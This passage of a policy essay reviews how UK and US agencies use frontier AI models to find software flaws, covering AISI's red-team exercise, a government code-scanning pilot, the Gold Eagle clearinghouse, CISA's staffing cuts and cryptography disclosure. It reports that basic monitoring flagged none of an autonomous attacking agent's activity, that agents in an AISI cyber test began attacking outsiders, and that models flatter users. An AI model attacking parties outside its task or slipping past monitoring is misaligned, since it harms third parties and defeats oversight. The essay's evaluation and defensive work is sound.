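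An attacker had to chain five steps to exploit that flaw, and could then reach other users' work without the victims doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150 in usage, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw.

The false alarms came mainly from the source code reviews. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems the model flagged were less serious than it had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and the code already had protections elsewhere against some of the rest. AISI gives no false alarm rate, so it would be hard for another organisation to estimate how many engineers it would need for the same work.

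The exercise also tested the platform's monitoring systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over login credentials. This is only one case, but it suggests that organisations relying on basic monitoring could easily miss an AI attacker.

A search like this finds only the kinds of problem its designers think to look for. The exercise tested whether an attacker could steal AISI's data, but it did not cover whether the institute's own agents could harm anyone else. Less than three weeks after AISI published the results, agents in one of its cyber tests began attacking outsiders.

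### Scanning the British government's code

The institute has also helped test models on other public systems. In June 2026 the NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, said models were finding flaws inside government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* gives the best measured results. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the institute's parent department. It held weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan code the government had already published. The NCSC and the institute supplied specialists.

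In a month, the teams found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on model usage, or about £32 per weakness. They fixed all the critical ones and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. One critical flaw was in the code behind an important digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed change to the code, and the government's automated system would run them. The attacker might then have stolen the system's access keys and altered the code.

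The low cost per finding is slightly misleading, because someone has to check each one. If each check took half a day on average, 407 findings would need about 200 working days. At the department's average staff cost of £84,000 a year, and assuming 220 working days a year, the checks would cost about £78,000, six times as much as the models.

The total of 407 also includes problems that departments already knew about and had dealt with. The case study doesn't give the number of critical flaws or the number that ordinary scanning tools would have found anyway. One team ran those tools first and gave the results to a model, so a second phase could fairly easily measure how many more flaws the model finds than the tools do.

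Still, the pilot is useful evidence because it found and fixed flaws in real public systems. Other governments can also learn from its methods. The best results came when teams divided the work into small tasks and used a separate stage to challenge each finding. One team used six stages, and its software downgraded a finding after detecting that a backup mechanism was already in place.

The choice of model mattered less, since many recent models were about equally good at scanning code. A country without early access to the newest model can therefore do a lot with one it can already buy. The newest models are probably more useful for finding long attack routes. In the institute's own exercise, the most capable models were the ones that chained several flaws together.

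The teams started with published code partly because they could send it to AI companies with little extra review. Attackers can scan the same code for the same £13,000, so there is good reason to scan it first. The next phase will include private code, which is harder for attackers to read but may contain more mistakes because it hasn't been through the government's pre-publication checks.

### American agencies' use of frontier models

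American agencies also use frontier models for defence, but they have published much less about the results. In March 2026 the White House budget office was working with agencies to adopt AI tools that protect federal networks, according to the *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence*. By April the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Axios reported, although the NSA's parent department was calling the company a "supply chain risk".

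Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that officials also discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans of federal agencies' networks. Anonymous sources told CPO Magazine that a CISA team was using the model on government software and had found a "large number" of flaws. Outsiders can't compare this work with the British pilot without counts of the flaws found and fixed.

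### The clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 as Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In outline, it works like this:

1. **Intake.** A company or researcher reports a flaw found with AI. Gold Eagle's software removes duplicates and helps to check that the flaw is real.
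2. **Disclosure.** If the report qualifies, it opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA uses to coordinate with software makers, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains.
3. **Repair.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
4. **Distribution.** The clearinghouse sends information about flaws and repairs to the organisations that run the affected systems. Some of it goes through industry groups. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* says that the group will pass useful information on to water companies.

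Removing duplicates is valuable because many organisations now use the same few models to look for flaws in the same open-source software, so its maintainers can expect to receive the same report repeatedly. Flaws in this software are also hard to track down, because many commercial products contain it and few companies document where they use it. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* gives the example of Log4J, a logging tool with a flaw that hackers exploited in 2021. Finding and fixing the affected software took months.

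According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates this work and doesn't order companies to fix anything. It also can't do much for a company that has no engineers to install a patch. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

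Companies may also hesitate to take part. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that report flaws. A company might reasonably fear a lawsuit or regulatory action, especially if the flaw has no fix yet. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers.

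Companies' main legal protection when they share information about threats is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some liability. A senior official said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law was due to expire on 30 September, but by mid-November the expiry date was in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Short extensions are a poor basis for a programme that asks companies to reveal their weaknesses, because their lawyers can't tell whether the protection will last.

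### Deadlines and deliveries

| Task in the order | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Form the clearinghouse | 2 July | Launched by 14 July, with software released on 14 August |
| Issue directives on defending civilian agencies | 2 July | CISA had issued a directive on priorities for repairs by early September |
| Help local bodies and small operators get defensive tools | 2 July | Operators can apply to join Gold Eagle, but the funding was unclear in July |
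| Design the terms of early access for "trusted partners" | 1 August | An official called the terms final on 3 August, but the text was still unpublished on 10 September |

The administration delivered the clearinghouse and the terms of early access roughly on time. CISA's directive is also sensible because it encourages agencies to first fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit, instead of treating all flaws equally, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has called for "ruthless prioritization".

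Help for small organisations is the least certain part. The order says operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the Treasury did not specifically ask Congress for money for the clearinghouse in the next budget, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would pay for wider services to states and local authorities.

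Some states are acting on their own. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. A poorer state might struggle to do the same.

Early access for trusted partners has also favoured large organisations so far. Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April. A large bank can immediately assign a team to use such a model, while a small water company would probably gain more from a tested patch and someone to install it.

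### CISA, the weak link

CISA is supposed to help protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, but Axios reported that in April the NSA had Mythos Preview and CISA did not. CISA got full access about a week before 17 June, more than two months after Anthropic announced the model, but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

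The agency had also lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the president's next budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, about a quarter of the staff. Together, these cuts would leave CISA with about half its early-2025 staff. A source told Axios that Trump associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

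On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that the group could struggle to work with operators without CISA.

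The omission looks stranger given the task force's agenda. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA already works with these operators and would be an obvious agency to receive the reports.

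The administration says the whole government shares the job. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. In its launch statement for Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) named CISA as one of the agencies behind the clearinghouse. In May, CISA's acting director told staff that the agency planned to hire, a sign that the cuts might be partly reversed.

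This reply is somewhat persuasive, because CISA's absence from public discussions doesn't prove that it has no role in private. The agency has also kept working. In September it launched VINCE-NT, an upgraded version of its vulnerability disclosure platform that it hosts itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

But the reply doesn't explain how a much smaller agency can handle many more flaws. In the British pilot, models flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and the real ones still had to go through the normal repair process. Restoring some of CISA's staff would probably do more for American defences than creating another coordinating body.

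### Fraud and other harms to society

The UK institute also studies ways to make society more resilient to AI. In October 2024 it offered researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on *systemic safety*, which looks at the risks AI poses to the wider systems that people depend on. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, worth at most £4 million in total unless it later raised the limit. AISI's index of its work lists the awards but no overall assessment of what they achieved.

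In early 2026 the institute published a method for measuring how much text-based models can help criminals in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. It is also working with the AI voice company ElevenLabs on the security and social effects of voice AI, and with government and outside experts on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In June it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. The test is relevant to fraud because a scam may depend on the victim believing they are talking to a person.

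The institute also studies how models influence people. It published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025, after earlier research on how people use chatbots for political information. In another paper, it found that the wording of a user's message affects how readily a model flatters or agrees with the user (*sycophancy*).

Most of this work measures a problem or develops a way to measure it. That is a reasonable start, but there is less evidence that it has protected anyone than there is for the cyber work. One difficulty is that a software patch can't fix fraud. If the institute showed that a model could run a convincing investment scam, a bank might delay suspicious payments, a phone company might block calls and the model's developer might tighten its safeguards. For each finding, the institute could name the organisations that should act and report a year later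 on whether they did.

### The choice between warning and secrecy

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

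The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

A short period of secrecy usually makes sense for an ordinary software flaw. The maker writes a patch, customers install it and the details come out afterwards. A weakness in a widely used encryption method is much harder to handle this way, because thousands of products may need to change and some are difficult to update. Their makers can't start until someone tells them about the weakness, and it won't stay secret for long once thousands of companies know.

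Even a vague warning carries some risk. Attackers who learn that a particular encryption method is weak know where to look, and they may have capable models to help them search. But delaying the warning would expose more data, because people would keep using the weak method in the meantime. Unlike most systems, encrypted data can be copied today and broken into years later.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume these discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The short lag between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks supports her view, although nobody knows whether the lag is as short in advanced mathematics.

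The NSA is also a questionable choice to control the timing alone, because it spies on foreign systems and could benefit from a weakness staying secret. NIST, which sets American encryption standards, should have an equal say.

The two agencies could agree on a staged warning with fixed dates. They would first tell the companies that maintain the most widely used encryption software, then publish the name of the affected method and a recommended replacement, and withhold the details of the attack until most important systems had switched. If the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, the agencies have time to do this properly. But they should set the dates now, because another laboratory may already be close to the same discovery.
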